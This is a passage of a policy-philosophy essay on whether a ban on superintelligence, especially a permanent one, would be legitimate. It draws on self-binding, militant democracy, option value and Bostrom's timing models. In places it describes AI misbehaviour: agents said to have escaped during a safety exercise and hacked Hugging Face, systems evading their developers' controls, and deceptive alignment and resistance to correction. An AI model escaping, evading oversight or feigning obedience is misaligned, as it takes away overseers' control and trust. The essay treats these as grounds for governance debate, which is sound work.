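### Are we the clearer-headed ones?

The comparison also requires that we have better judgment now than people will have when they want to lift the ban. That may be true for the next few years, if the pressure to build grows as the technology gets closer. One of Elster's conditions for self-binding is that binding oneself now must be easier than resisting the temptation later. A ban meets this condition if it is easier to enact before companies have built their businesses around systems close to superintelligence.

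We are not deciding calmly, though, because the race to build superintelligence has started and much of the current support for a ban follows an alarming incident, the hack of Hugging Face. Fear can cloud judgment just as temptation can, and if a ban is passed in a panic, people should be free to correct it later.

When a ban lasts a century, what each generation knows matters more than how calmly it decides. Circe had told Ulysses what the song did and how to survive it, and nothing he could learn while tied to the mast would have made it wise to swim ashore. We don't know whether superintelligence can be made safe. People in 2126 might know, and if they wanted to lift the ban because they had solved the problem, they would, like a captain who had learned that the sirens were dead, have a good reason to change course.

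*Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of Elster's 2000 book, lists several ways people bind themselves, including removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, and keeping themselves from knowing that it exists. Ulysses had himself tied up with ropes so that he could hear the Sirens' song without being able to follow it, and he plugged his crew's ears with wax so that they would not hear it at all. A ban on precursor systems would put later generations in the crew's position, because it would keep them from doing the research that could show whether the danger had passed.

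### Binding ourselves, and binding people in 2126

Suppose in 2027 the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence for ten years, because both expect the pressure to grow and neither trusts itself or the other to resist it. Most American voters in 2037 would have been old enough to vote when the agreement began. Both countries would know from the start when it would end, and each would have an outside party to hold it to its word. Many citizens would have opposed the agreement, so Waldron's objection would still have some force, and Chinese citizens would have had no free vote on it. But the agreement would resemble the order Ulysses gave as closely as a political decision can.

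A conditional ban fits the comparison with Ulysses less well, since nobody knows when its condition will be met. It can still offer a real release if people can do the research needed to meet the condition and somebody has the authority to declare it met. *Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert, 2017) describes the power to amend a constitution as the key that lets citizens unlock their own handcuffs. A ban without an end date needs a similar means of lifting it, which the people it binds must be able to use.

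If the ban were still in force in 2126, almost nobody who chose it would be alive. The people living under it might know far more than those who chose it, and if it were irrevocable, they could never be released from it. Supporters could reply that the American people is the same people in 2126 as in 2027, as Rubenfeld's theory implies. This would answer the complaint that the ban bound somebody else, but it would not show that Americans in 2027 had better judgment than Americans in 2126.

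The comparison with Ulysses therefore supports binding ourselves during a race, for a limited time or until a condition we can check is met, but it gives almost no support to binding people a century from now. Each later generation could choose to renew the ban, much as governments chose in 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each renewal would be self-restraint, because the people who renewed the ban would live under it themselves.

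A supporter of an irrevocable ban may reply that a single failure to renew a ban could be fatal, so the people of 2126 will need to be bound more than we do. That may be true, but it is a reason to protect people from a decision that they or their neighbors might make, and our consent to being bound ourselves cannot provide that reason. Supporters would need to show that superintelligence threatened something that no generation may give up on behalf of future people, such as their power to govern themselves.

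## Banning superintelligence to protect self-government

Under the doctrine of militant democracy, a democracy may restrict choices that would abolish it, and some democracies already do. To justify a ban on superintelligence under this doctrine, supporters would have to show that superintelligence would take self-government away from people in 2126, but they would not have to assume that those people will have worse judgment than we do.

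### From Weimar to the party ban

Karl Loewenstein, a political scientist who had left Germany after the Nazis came to power, was the first to call for a militant democracy. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he argued that fascists had used free speech, elections and seats in parliament to gain the power to abolish all three. The German republic had defended itself feebly. For example, its 1932 ban on political uniforms in public lasted less than two months.

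Loewenstein considered the objection that no law can suppress an idea. Germany, for example, had outlawed socialism from 1878 to 1890, but the Social Democrats came back. He answered that fascism was only a technique for taking power, so legislators could block its methods one at a time. He also compared the fight against fascism to a war, and was willing to defend democracy "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

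West Germany wrote the doctrine into its constitution in 1949. Article 79(3) contains the eternity clause, and Article 21(2) allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". The court banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. *12 Thesen zum NPD Urteil*, a German commentary, counts five applications for a ban up to 2017, of which only those two succeeded.

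### How near and how real the threat must be

In 1998 Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the Welfare Party (Refah Partisi), which held 158 of the 450 seats in parliament and had recently governed in a coalition for about a year. Its leaders had proposed separate legal systems for different religious groups, and some had spoken of using force. The party challenged the ban at the European Court of Human Rights. ICNL's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* records that three of the seven judges who first heard the case thought the ban disproportionate, but in February 2003 a Grand Chamber of 17 judges unanimously upheld it.

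The Grand Chamber asked whether there was plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was "sufficiently imminent". It also asked whether the leaders' words and acts could fairly count as the party's own, and whether they together amounted to a plan for an undemocratic society. On imminence, the judges cited an opinion poll suggesting that Refah could win 67 percent of the vote within about four years. They held that a state need not wait until such a party has taken power and begun carrying out its plans.

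In 2017 the German court faced a much weaker party, the National Democratic Party (NPD), which wanted to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans and worked systematically toward it. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017*, the Federal Constitutional Court nonetheless refused to ban the party because it found no "specific and weighty indications" that the party could succeed. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in the federal or state parliaments. The judges also abandoned a rule from the Communist Party case. Under that rule, according to the court's press release *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany*, a party could be banned even if it had no foreseeable prospect of success.

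Under the new German test, success need only be possible, not probable. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018) explains that the judges defended this relatively low bar by pointing to the Nazi party's almost legal rise to power. Both courts require evidence of a real danger as well as hostile aims, but the German court is prepared to act earlier.

### Protecting participation or protecting correction

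Recent theorists have tried to justify such bans while restricting as little as possible. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* describes their shared approach as identifying what is essential to democracy, defending that, and leaving everything else to politics.

The American political scientist Alexander Kirshner treats everyone's right to take part in politics as essential. Opponents of democracy have this right too, so a government may restrict them only to protect other people's participation. One of his cases is the Democratic Party during Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War, when white supremacists fought to keep Black citizens from voting. He thinks banning even a splinter group has "democratic costs" and that a government should count them.

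Rijpkema (2015), in *Weerbare democratie*, builds on a lecture that the Dutch constitutional lawyer George van den Bergh gave in 1936. In a democracy, people make decisions, live with the consequences and change the decisions they regret. If they abolish democracy, they lose the peaceful means of reversing that decision, so a democracy may oppose its own abolition. Rijpkema calls this idea "democracy as self-correction". He argues that self-correction depends on regular free elections, real competition between parties, and free speech, and that a democracy may legitimately act against a party when it threatens these.

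The two theories could lead to different conclusions about superintelligence. A country might hand its economy and defense to a system nobody can switch off, but keep holding elections. Everyone could still vote and run for office, but the winners couldn't change anything important. Kirshner's theory rules this out only if the right to participate includes a right to have some effect, which it plausibly does. Rijpkema's theory rules it out more directly, because voters could no longer correct their mistakes.

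On Kirshner's view, a ban on superintelligence does little harm to self-government, because it takes away nobody's vote. But it would do great harm if the government also stopped people from campaigning to lift the ban.

### The argument for a ban

Rijpkema's theory gives supporters of a ban the following argument:

1. A people governs itself only while humans can still reverse its collective decisions.
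2. Superintelligence would probably end that ability.
3. A democracy may forbid what would probably end its self-government.
4. So a democracy may forbid superintelligence.

Step 1 requires that people keep the general power to reconsider, not that every decision be reversible. A country that lets a species die out cannot bring it back, but it can still change its conservation laws and sack the minister.

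Step 3 extends the doctrine of militant democracy from parties to anything else that would have the same effect. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen would have rejected it, because he held that democrats must not interfere with the democratic process even to save democracy from its enemies. His position is consistent, and it gives no government an excuse to silence its opponents. But a majority that gave up self-government would also be giving it up for people who were too young to vote or not yet born. Those people could never take it back, so the majority would be doing what Jefferson complained of.

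Step 3 also gives only a permission. Rijpkema compares the power to ban a political party to a prosecutor's discretion. The state may use it but does not have to, and should normally hold back until the danger exceeds the harm a ban would do to democracy.

### Would superintelligence end self-government?

The argument depends mostly on step 2, and people could lose control in more than one way. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti 2026) describes a sudden loss. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, expects superintelligent systems to pursue their own objectives and to be capable of overpowering any country's security forces. He points out that developers don't understand how even today's systems work inside. He adds that if one scientist did find a way to control superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from building it without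 that method, so one controllable system would not be enough to make the world safe.

Suppose instead that people deliberately give a superintelligence limited official powers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) tests this case against six requirements for public institutions. Democracies already delegate decisions to experts, such as central bankers, whom most voters could not replace. This works because legislators can monitor the bank, judge its results and take its powers back, but a superintelligence would understand the legislators far better than they understood it.

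Rost also argues that the usual checks would fail together. If legislators miss a central bank's mistake, a court or a journalist may still catch it. But legislators, judges and journalists would all need to understand what a superintelligence was doing, and if that were beyond human ability, adding more of them would not help.

Rost finds structural failures on four of the six requirements and thinks that better institutions might remedy two of them. The other two are harder to remedy. Citizens could not understand the reasons for the system's decisions, and the system would dominate them, however kindly it behaved, because they could not effectively control it. Rost does not count corrigibility, people's ability to correct the system or shut it down, among the four failures, and treats it as an open research question whether a system capable of resisting correction could be made to accept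 it. Since step 2 is about corrigibility, Rost's analysis better supports the claim that rule by superintelligence would be illegitimate than the claim that it would be irreversible.

A system that only designed drugs would have no official powers to take back. Still, Rost expects constant pressure to widen the role of any system that outperformed every human institution. This suggests how people might gradually lose control without a coup.

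Kulveit and others called this kind of loss gradual disempowerment in 2025. A ministry might let an AI system set interest rates, then plan hospitals, then draft laws, because it did each job better than the officials. Each step would be reversible at the time. After thirty years, though, few officials might know how to do the work, and switching the system off could stop the hospitals, so parliament could be unable to use powers it still legally held. Governments have also had to listen to citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they would need citizens less if machines did the work.

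Existing defenses of democracy may not suit such a slow decline. In *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, Ginsburg and Huq (2018) warn that techniques that once protected democracies from their enemies may not work against "death by a thousand cuts". A court can ban a party that plans to seize power, but it is harder to decide which of a thousand sensible-looking delegations to forbid.

Gradual disempowerment is an awkward reason to ban superintelligence, because a ban might not prevent it. It could happen with systems that were merely cheaper and better than people at most office work. It would also give people years to notice and change course. The risk supports limits on what governments hand over to machines at least as strongly as it supports a ban on building the most capable ones.

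The disempowerment clause in the Sanders–Casar bill targets sudden disempowerment. In their summary, Sanders and Casar give the example of overthrowing or undermining the American government. Nobody plans a gradual disempowerment, so a test of whether a system can plan disempowerment would probably miss the gradual kind.

The clause also judges a system only by what it can do, not by its aims. The German court did almost the reverse in 2017, when it declined to ban a party with hostile aims because the party had no means of achieving them. Supporters of the clause can reply that a party publishes its program, whereas nobody can yet reliably tell what a machine's aims are. They can add Rost's point about domination, which holds whatever the system's aims. These replies are good as long as the system's power really is uncontrolled.

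Step 2 is thus plausible for any superintelligence built before people know how to keep control of it. Whether it will always be true depends on whether Bengio or Fry is right about safety research.

### A technology is not a party

Party bans are controversial because they restrict people's political rights. A machine has no right to stand for election, so banning one is easier to justify. Loewenstein's reply about ideas also works better here than it did for fascism. Contrary to his claim, many fascists did hold a set of beliefs, but a ban on building a machine leaves everyone free to believe that somebody should build it.

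A ban on superintelligence does not leave everyone free to do research, however. Rijpkema recommends banning a party without banning the issues it raised, so that its former supporters have less reason to re-establish it. Similarly, a government that bans superintelligence could keep funding research into the diseases that advocates hope superintelligence would cure, and could allow work on AI safety. A broad ban on precursor systems could make that safety work very difficult.

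A party ban can also do some good without working perfectly. Rijpkema cites evidence that the parties that succeeded Refah in Turkey and Vlaams Blok in Belgium were less antidemocratic than the originals. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, might fail completely if it drove one capable laboratory underground. This difference doesn't undermine the right to ban superintelligence, but a government can't justify such a ban by pointing to the benefits of party bans.

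### Acting on a forecast

The European judges could examine Refah's speeches, seats and polling, but no superintelligence exists to examine. Rost cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for human-level machine intelligence was 2047, but warns that such forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded and do not establish that anyone will build superintelligence. If "sufficiently imminent" means that the danger is already taking shape in a particular organization, a ban today may be too early.

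But the courts' concern with timing comes from how parties gain power. A party usually grows over several elections, which gives a court time to intervene. Rijpkema thinks it is too early to ban a party when it is founded and too late when it is about to win a majority, as the Islamic Salvation Front was in Algeria. With superintelligence, there may be very little time between the first clear sign of danger and the loss of control. The German standard seems to suit such a danger better than the European one because it lets a state act once success is possible.

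Acting early may also reduce the harm a ban does. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* distinguishes the risk a party poses from the harm of banning it. A party with 15 of 100 seats may not yet threaten democracy, but it already has many followers who might resist a ban, so an earlier ban might have done less harm. As an AI industry grows, it similarly gains employees, investors and customers who might resist a ban.

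Taken too far, this reasoning would let a government ban anything it could imagine going wrong. The German requirement of specific and weighty indications guards against that. For superintelligence, these might include tests in which AI systems evaded their developers' controls, and evidence that methods of control were not keeping up with the systems. The German judges found that the NPD had no prospect of success at the time, so a court could reach a different finding if the party grew. By the same standard, a government would have to keep producing evidence of danger to justify continuing a ban on superintelligence.

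### Abuse of emergency reasoning

The doctrine can lead people to violate fundamental principles, as Loewenstein was willing to do. According to e-flux's *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US*, the historian Udi Greenberg argues that this way of thinking influenced the American government during the Second World War, when it held Japanese Americans and thousands of Latin Americans in detention camps. An official who said that humanity's survival was at stake could try to justify almost anything.

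Critics also find the doctrine elitist. *Citizens as Militant Democrats* describes a long-standing charge that militant democracy works from the top down and resembles technocracy, or rule by experts. A ban on superintelligence is particularly open to this charge because few voters can judge for themselves whether a system can disempower them.

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would add little to their power. The ban would also stop governments from building superintelligence themselves. Since advanced AI still needs large numbers of specialized chips, officials could enforce a ban without intruding much on ordinary life.

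That reply is fair for the next few years. But according to the same page, AI development might be possible on a laptop within ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, and the proposal there is to prevent that. Governments would then need the power to hold back much of computing, which is far greater than the power to close one line of research.

Rijpkema proposes safeguards against the misuse of party bans that would also suit a ban on superintelligence. Under these safeguards, independent courts should make the final decision, with at least one chance of appeal, and an international court should be able to review it. The request for a ban should come from a body at some distance from politicians, such as a public prosecutor. If a department of AI classified a harmless system as disempowering, its developers could challenge the evidence before judges independent of the department.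 The judges would still need technical advice, but they would have to give their reasons in public.

### A superintelligence that left people in charge

A superintelligence might answer scientific questions, hold no office and shut down whenever an elected parliament tells it to. If independent researchers had confirmed all this, and no other developer could build a version without these limits, Step 2 would be false of that system. A democracy might still have reasons to forbid it, such as protecting jobs, but it could not claim to be defending its own existence.

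Supporters of a permanent ban can answer that nobody could ever confirm that a superintelligence was obedient. Rost discusses deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and pursues other goals after its release. A very capable system would presumably be better at this. As long as nobody can tell an obedient superintelligence from one that is pretending, a democracy may reasonably forbid both. But the claim that nobody could ever confirm obedience is about the limits of testing, and later researchers could prove it wrong.

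Supporters of a ban can also answer that people would keep the off switch but gradually become too afraid to use it. That could well happen if the system ran the power grid and the banks. Parliament could reduce the risk by limiting what the system ran and by regularly practising going without it. If those measures worked, the case for a ban would be weaker.

### Why the ban itself must stay correctable

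The argument therefore justifies banning systems for as long as they would disempower people. That could be forever if Fry is right. If Bengio is right, it might be until the 2060s, and the permission to ban them would end sooner for some systems than for others.

Supporters of an irrevocable ban may say that Rijpkema's own reasoning favors them, since lifting the ban could be irreversible. Like the reply to Jefferson's objection, this argument holds only while the danger lasts.

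Rijpkema allows a democracy to remove a choice only to protect its ability to correct itself. Once superintelligence no longer threatened that ability, a ban that nobody could lift would restrict that ability without protecting anything. This would still be much less serious than the end of democracy, since people could change every other law.

A constitution could instead permanently protect the principle that humans must remain able to reverse their collective decisions, and let later generations judge which systems would violate it. If they mistakenly allowed a system that disempowered them, they might never be able to correct the mistake. That is a strong reason to make them wait and to require very good evidence before they lift the ban, but it does not give us the right to decide for them, because they will have evidence that we lack.

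## Which choice is harder to undo, building or banning

Later generations will have evidence that we lack, but only if nobody builds an uncontrollable superintelligence first. Supporters of a ban can argue that if it turns out to be a mistake, a later legislature can lift it, but no legislature can recall a superintelligence that we have lost control of.

The argument that building is harder to undo than banning applies to an uncontrolled superintelligence and a revisable ban. It doesn't apply to every case, since people could switch off an obedient superintelligence but could not lift an irrevocable ban. Anyone who supports an irrevocable ban to avoid irreversible mistakes has to explain why the ban would not be one.

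### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have studied this kind of decision since 1974. That year, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article, asked how a government should decide whether to develop wild land. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now or decide later. It knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but nobody has studied most of the plants in the forest, and one of them might contain a valuable medicine. If the government clears the forest now, it can never find out. Waiting lets it keep the forest if the plants prove valuable and clear it if they don't.

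Option value is the extra worth of a choice that can still be changed when more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for it. Let A be the worth of leaving things as they are and B the worth of going ahead. Both depend on something we don't yet know, such as what is in the forest. E stands for the expected value, which is the average over all the possibilities, weighted by how probable each one is. Then:

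Option value = E[the larger of A and B] − the larger of E[A] and E[B]

The first term describes someone who learns the facts and then picks the better option. The second describes someone who picks the option that looks better on average before learning the facts. Option value can't be negative, because a person who learns the facts can still make the choice she would have made without them. It also doesn't depend on her being cautious. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, compared only the averages and so left out option value.

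### A worked example

Suppose that a future without superintelligence is worth 0, a future with safe superintelligence is worth 100, and a catastrophe is worth -1,000. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If people wait, they learn for certain whether superintelligence would be safe, but the delay reduces the gain from 100 to 90. These numbers are invented, and the pattern matters more than the totals.

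| Choice | If superintelligence is safe (90%) | If it is catastrophic (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | 90 − 100 = −10 |
| Revisable ban, then decide | 90 | 0 | 81 + 0 = 81 |
| Irrevocable ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both bans are better than building now, the irrevocable one by only 10 points and the revisable one by 91. In this example, we have reason to ban superintelligence because a mistake would be terrible and we don't yet know whether we would be making one. That is also a reason to prefer the revisable ban, which lets people act on what they learn.

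The result doesn't depend much on the 10 percent. If people had to choose between building now and never building, they should build whenever the chance of catastrophe was below about 9 percent. If they could wait and learn, they should wait whenever it was above about 1 percent. At 5 percent, for example, building now is worth 45 and waiting is worth 85.5.

Counting the loss of everything as a million instead of 1,000, which a supporter of an irrevocable ban might call far too small, makes building now look much worse. It does not change how the two bans compare, because successors who know the truth never build the dangerous system. The size of the catastrophe affects that comparison only if successors can be wrong. Real successors can be wrong, and their mistakes would lower the 81.

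### If waiting teaches nothing

Suppose instead that people in 2060 know no more than we do. The chance of catastrophe is still 10 percent, and building would then be worth 81 − 100, or −19. They should keep the ban, so the revisable ban is worth 0, the same as the irrevocable one. As Fisher points out, the option to postpone a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting.

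If Stephen Fry is right that nobody could ever control a superintelligence, sensible successors would lose nothing by having the power to lift the ban, because they would look at the evidence and leave it in place.

Waiting can also help by making superintelligence safer, even if nobody ever becomes certain about it. If research cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 1 percent, building after the delay would be worth 89.1 − 10, or 79.1, nearly as much as with perfect knowledge. But both benefits of waiting depend on people doing the research. A ban so broad that it stopped safety work would cause the losses of delay and bring very little benefit.

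### What waiting costs

The example counts the harms of waiting as a tenth of the gain. The largest harm is probably that people die in the meantime. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths from disease, aging and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Bostrom is a philosopher who did much to make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, but he thinks an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably did what people wanted, could cure all diseases and reverse aging. Nobody knows whether it could. If it could prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of waiting would mean about six million preventable deaths.

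Even a ban that can be repealed is irreversible for people who die before the repeal. Someone who is 80 when a ban passes in 2027 gets no benefit if her grandchildren repeal it in 2060.

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence could help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons, and a ban would prolong the time they had to manage without that help. A civilization that barely survived a nuclear war in that time might also be unable to make advanced chips for centuries, so it could not build a superintelligence even if it lifted the ban.

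### How much delay is safety worth?

Bostrom's answer in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) favors very long delays. He imagined that people would eventually settle other star systems. If each of the roughly ten trillion stars in our supercluster (a group of galaxy clusters) could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than ten trillion potential lives.

This looks like an argument for building everything as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that we could cause would probably last years or decades. A delay loses a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (One percent of a billion years is 10 million.)

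The calculation depends on the assumptions that we should add up the welfare of everyone who might ever live, giving distant lives about as much weight as our own, and that people who waited a million years would build as good a civilization as we would. But even someone who accepts these assumptions has no reason to want a permanent ban, since it would give up the future that the delay was meant to protect.

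Bostrom noticed that the answer changes for someone with a person-affecting view, who cares only about people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of actual people, and dying of old age while waiting for a cure is bad for the same reason. Speed therefore has to be weighed against safety.

### How long should living people wait?

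In his 2026 paper Bostrom works out how much speed should count if we consider only people now alive. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

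(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to about 33 percent.

Since we could also launch later, Bostrom then adds time. Each year of waiting, about 2.5 percent of people die, and safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by some fixed proportion. Let *m*₀ be the death rate before launch (1/40 a year), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk declines. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk of catastrophe has fallen to:

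(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

At that point, the lives that another year of research would be expected to save no longer outweigh those that another year of waiting would cost. The formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
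| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The model's longest waits come when research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little and people might as well launch despite the risk, while very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary. Never launching is the best choice in the model only if the danger is extremely high and research barely reduces it.

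Bostrom tries several changes to this model. If people care less about the distant future, they should usually wait longer. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, a discount rate of 3 percent a year lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to about 11.3. People should also wait longer if a tenth extra century of life is worth less to them than the first. They should wait less if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer. People who are old, sick or very poor should also wait less, because they have less to lose and less time, so a ban would harm some of the worst-off people alive the most.

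Waiting would do much less harm if ordinary medicine found a way to slow aging. Bostrom estimates that if age-related decline were about to drop by 90 percent, a 50-year delay would carry no more risk of death than a delay of under ten years does now. A government that banned superintelligence could reduce the harm to its citizens by spending heavily on medical research.

### Learning before the launch

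A more elaborate model separates the years before anyone can build the system from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months of that pause, because researchers could then examine the real system and use it to help them. He often finds it best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

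If he is right, a ban would keep researchers at the stage where they learn more slowly. But in this model, a superintelligence stays where the researchers put it and cannot cause a catastrophe until somebody launches it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped during a safety exercise, so a laboratory probably could not count on months of undisturbed study of something far more capable.

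His last model adds safety tests. At first, the decision-makers don't know how dangerous the system is. Its chance of causing a catastrophe could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent, and riskier systems fail the tests more often. Bostrom finds that the decision-makers do better by responding to the test results than by fixing a launch date in advance. They should launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. Under an irrevocable ban, no test result can change the decision. This model bears more directly on the choice between bans than any other in the paper, and its lesson doesn't depend on counting only living people.

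### Who counts in these models

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it leaves out future generations and ignores what living people want, since many of them care about what happens after they die. He suspects that an ordinary person wouldn't accept a 95 percent risk, or even a 1 percent risk, of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody builds superintelligence.

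Bostrom says he is leaving the interests of possible future people for later work, and concludes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls the exclusion of possible future people a kind of deniability clause, which would let Bostrom disown the conclusions while policymakers acted on them. That is a little harsh, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it. But Bostrom adds no such qualification when he makes his main comparison, between developing superintelligence and risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

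If a patient dies in surgery she agreed to, her children survive, but a failed launch would kill the children too, including those whose parents had refused. Bostrom notes that his measure of risk could also stand for the fraction of people the launch is expected to kill, which makes the 97 percent figure less attractive. On that reading, the first model would justify killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. He offers this model only as a starting point, but the timing model also adds up years of life regardless of who loses them.

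The models are useful even to someone who rejects their conclusions, because they show that people alive today have a serious claim against a long ban. A legislature should consider that claim even if it gives more weight to the future. The 2003 and 2026 papers disagree about how long to wait, but neither gives much support to waiting forever.

### Temporary bans that become permanent

A ban that people could lift might still last forever if nobody ever lifts it. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the German government ordered a three-month shutdown of the country's seven oldest nuclear reactors. They never reopened, and Germany shut its last reactor in 2023. By contrast, the biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 resumed them the following year, after agreeing on safety rules.

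A pause on superintelligence might follow the German pattern for several reasons. If the law requires proof that a system is safe, developers may never be able to supply it, because a dangerous system might hide its intentions. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, lifting it could cause a sudden leap in what AI can do. That leap would get bigger every year, which would strengthen the case for waiting longer. People who feared for their jobs might also want to keep the pause, whatever safety researchers found.

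Bostrom worries that a pause could become a "permaban" through procrastination. He compares it to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but at every moment would rather wait a little longer. This could happen even if nobody was weak-willed, because the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer a delay of a few more decades, and when those decades had passed, a new group would have the same preference.

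He thinks the danger depends on who imposes the pause. If the leading company slows down to take extra care, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, especially if it comes from a political movement that has made the idea of superintelligence disreputable. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, since development couldn't continue anywhere.

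The German example only partly supports this worry. Voters had several elections in which they could have chosen parties that would keep nuclear power, so the phase-out lasted partly because enough of them accepted it. If people who understand the evidence keep renewing a ban on superintelligence, they still have the option to lift it and are choosing not to. The worry is more serious if the ban lasts because it has stopped anyone from gathering the evidence, or because the officials who enforce it have their own reasons to continue it.

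### Precautions can be irreversible too

Early writing on option value dealt mainly with irreversible development, such as clearing a forest, but a government can also make irreversible mistakes when it tries to prevent harm. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate change. Governments may spend money they can never recover if they act now, or allow warming they can never reverse if they wait. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the same point against people who think irreversible harm always justifies precaution.

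Option value therefore doesn't automatically favor a ban, and the economic theory behind it also has limits. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that uncertainty and the prospect of learning favor caution about irreversible investments in more cases than economists generally recognize. It finds an exception when people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later, as someone who expects to die soon may reasonably be.

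The two kinds of loss still differ greatly in size. A mistaken ten-year ban could cause many deaths, but the survivors could change course, whereas a mistaken launch could leave no survivors, or none with any power to choose. This is a good reason to accept some irreversible losses for a while, but those losses grow with every year of the ban. After a century, several billion people would have died without whatever a safe system might have offered them.

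## Whether a permanent ban is itself a form of lock-in

A ban that lasted ten thousand years might determine what kind of civilization humanity could ever become. Critics can therefore call a permanent ban a case of value lock-in, in which one set of values or rules governs the future for a very long time and cannot easily be changed. This objection is awkward for supporters of a ban who oppose superintelligence because they fear that whoever controlled it would fix the future in the same way.

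### What counts as lock-in

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses "value lock-in" for an event that makes a single value system, or set of value systems, persist for an extremely long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it by what an extremely well-informed observer would predict. Before the event, the observer would think that powerful actors might come to hold many different values. Afterwards, the observer would be almost certain that their values will stay within a much smaller range for at least millions of years.

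The philosopher Toby Ord's definition depends instead on what people are able to do. Finnveden and colleagues report that his book *The Precipice* (2020) describes lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilization's future become almost impossible to change. Suppose that voters in every century are free to lift a ban but study the evidence and decide to keep it, and that the well-informed observer could have predicted this. The ban would be locked in on the first definition but not on Ord's.

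Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition does not separate a rash decision to fix the future from the settled view of people who have thought hard and remain willing to change their minds. Legitimacy depends on that difference, so Ord's definition is more useful here. On his definition, an irrevocable ban would be lock-in if it worked, but a ban that people could really repeal would not.

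### A catastrophe that everyone survives

Bostrom (2013) and Ord count any permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. Bostrom's definition includes "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" refers to intelligent life that began on Earth (quoted in *Existential risk is badly named*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum). A civilization that stayed comfortable for a million years but became only a small part of what it could have been would fit this definition.

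A ban on superintelligence would fit this definition only if it lasted more or less forever, since a civilization that lifted it after a thousand years could still have nearly all of its future ahead of it. Safe superintelligence would also have to be possible, because if Stephen Fry is right that nobody could ever control a superintelligence, there would be no such potential to lose.

People would also have to be unable to get most of the same benefits more slowly without superintelligence, and that is uncertain. Human scientists with narrower AI tools might cure most diseases in a few centuries. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a society that halted all technological progress might be unable to leave Earth before the expanding Sun ended life here. But that danger is a few billion years away, and a ban on superintelligence wouldn't have to stop anyone from building spacecraft.

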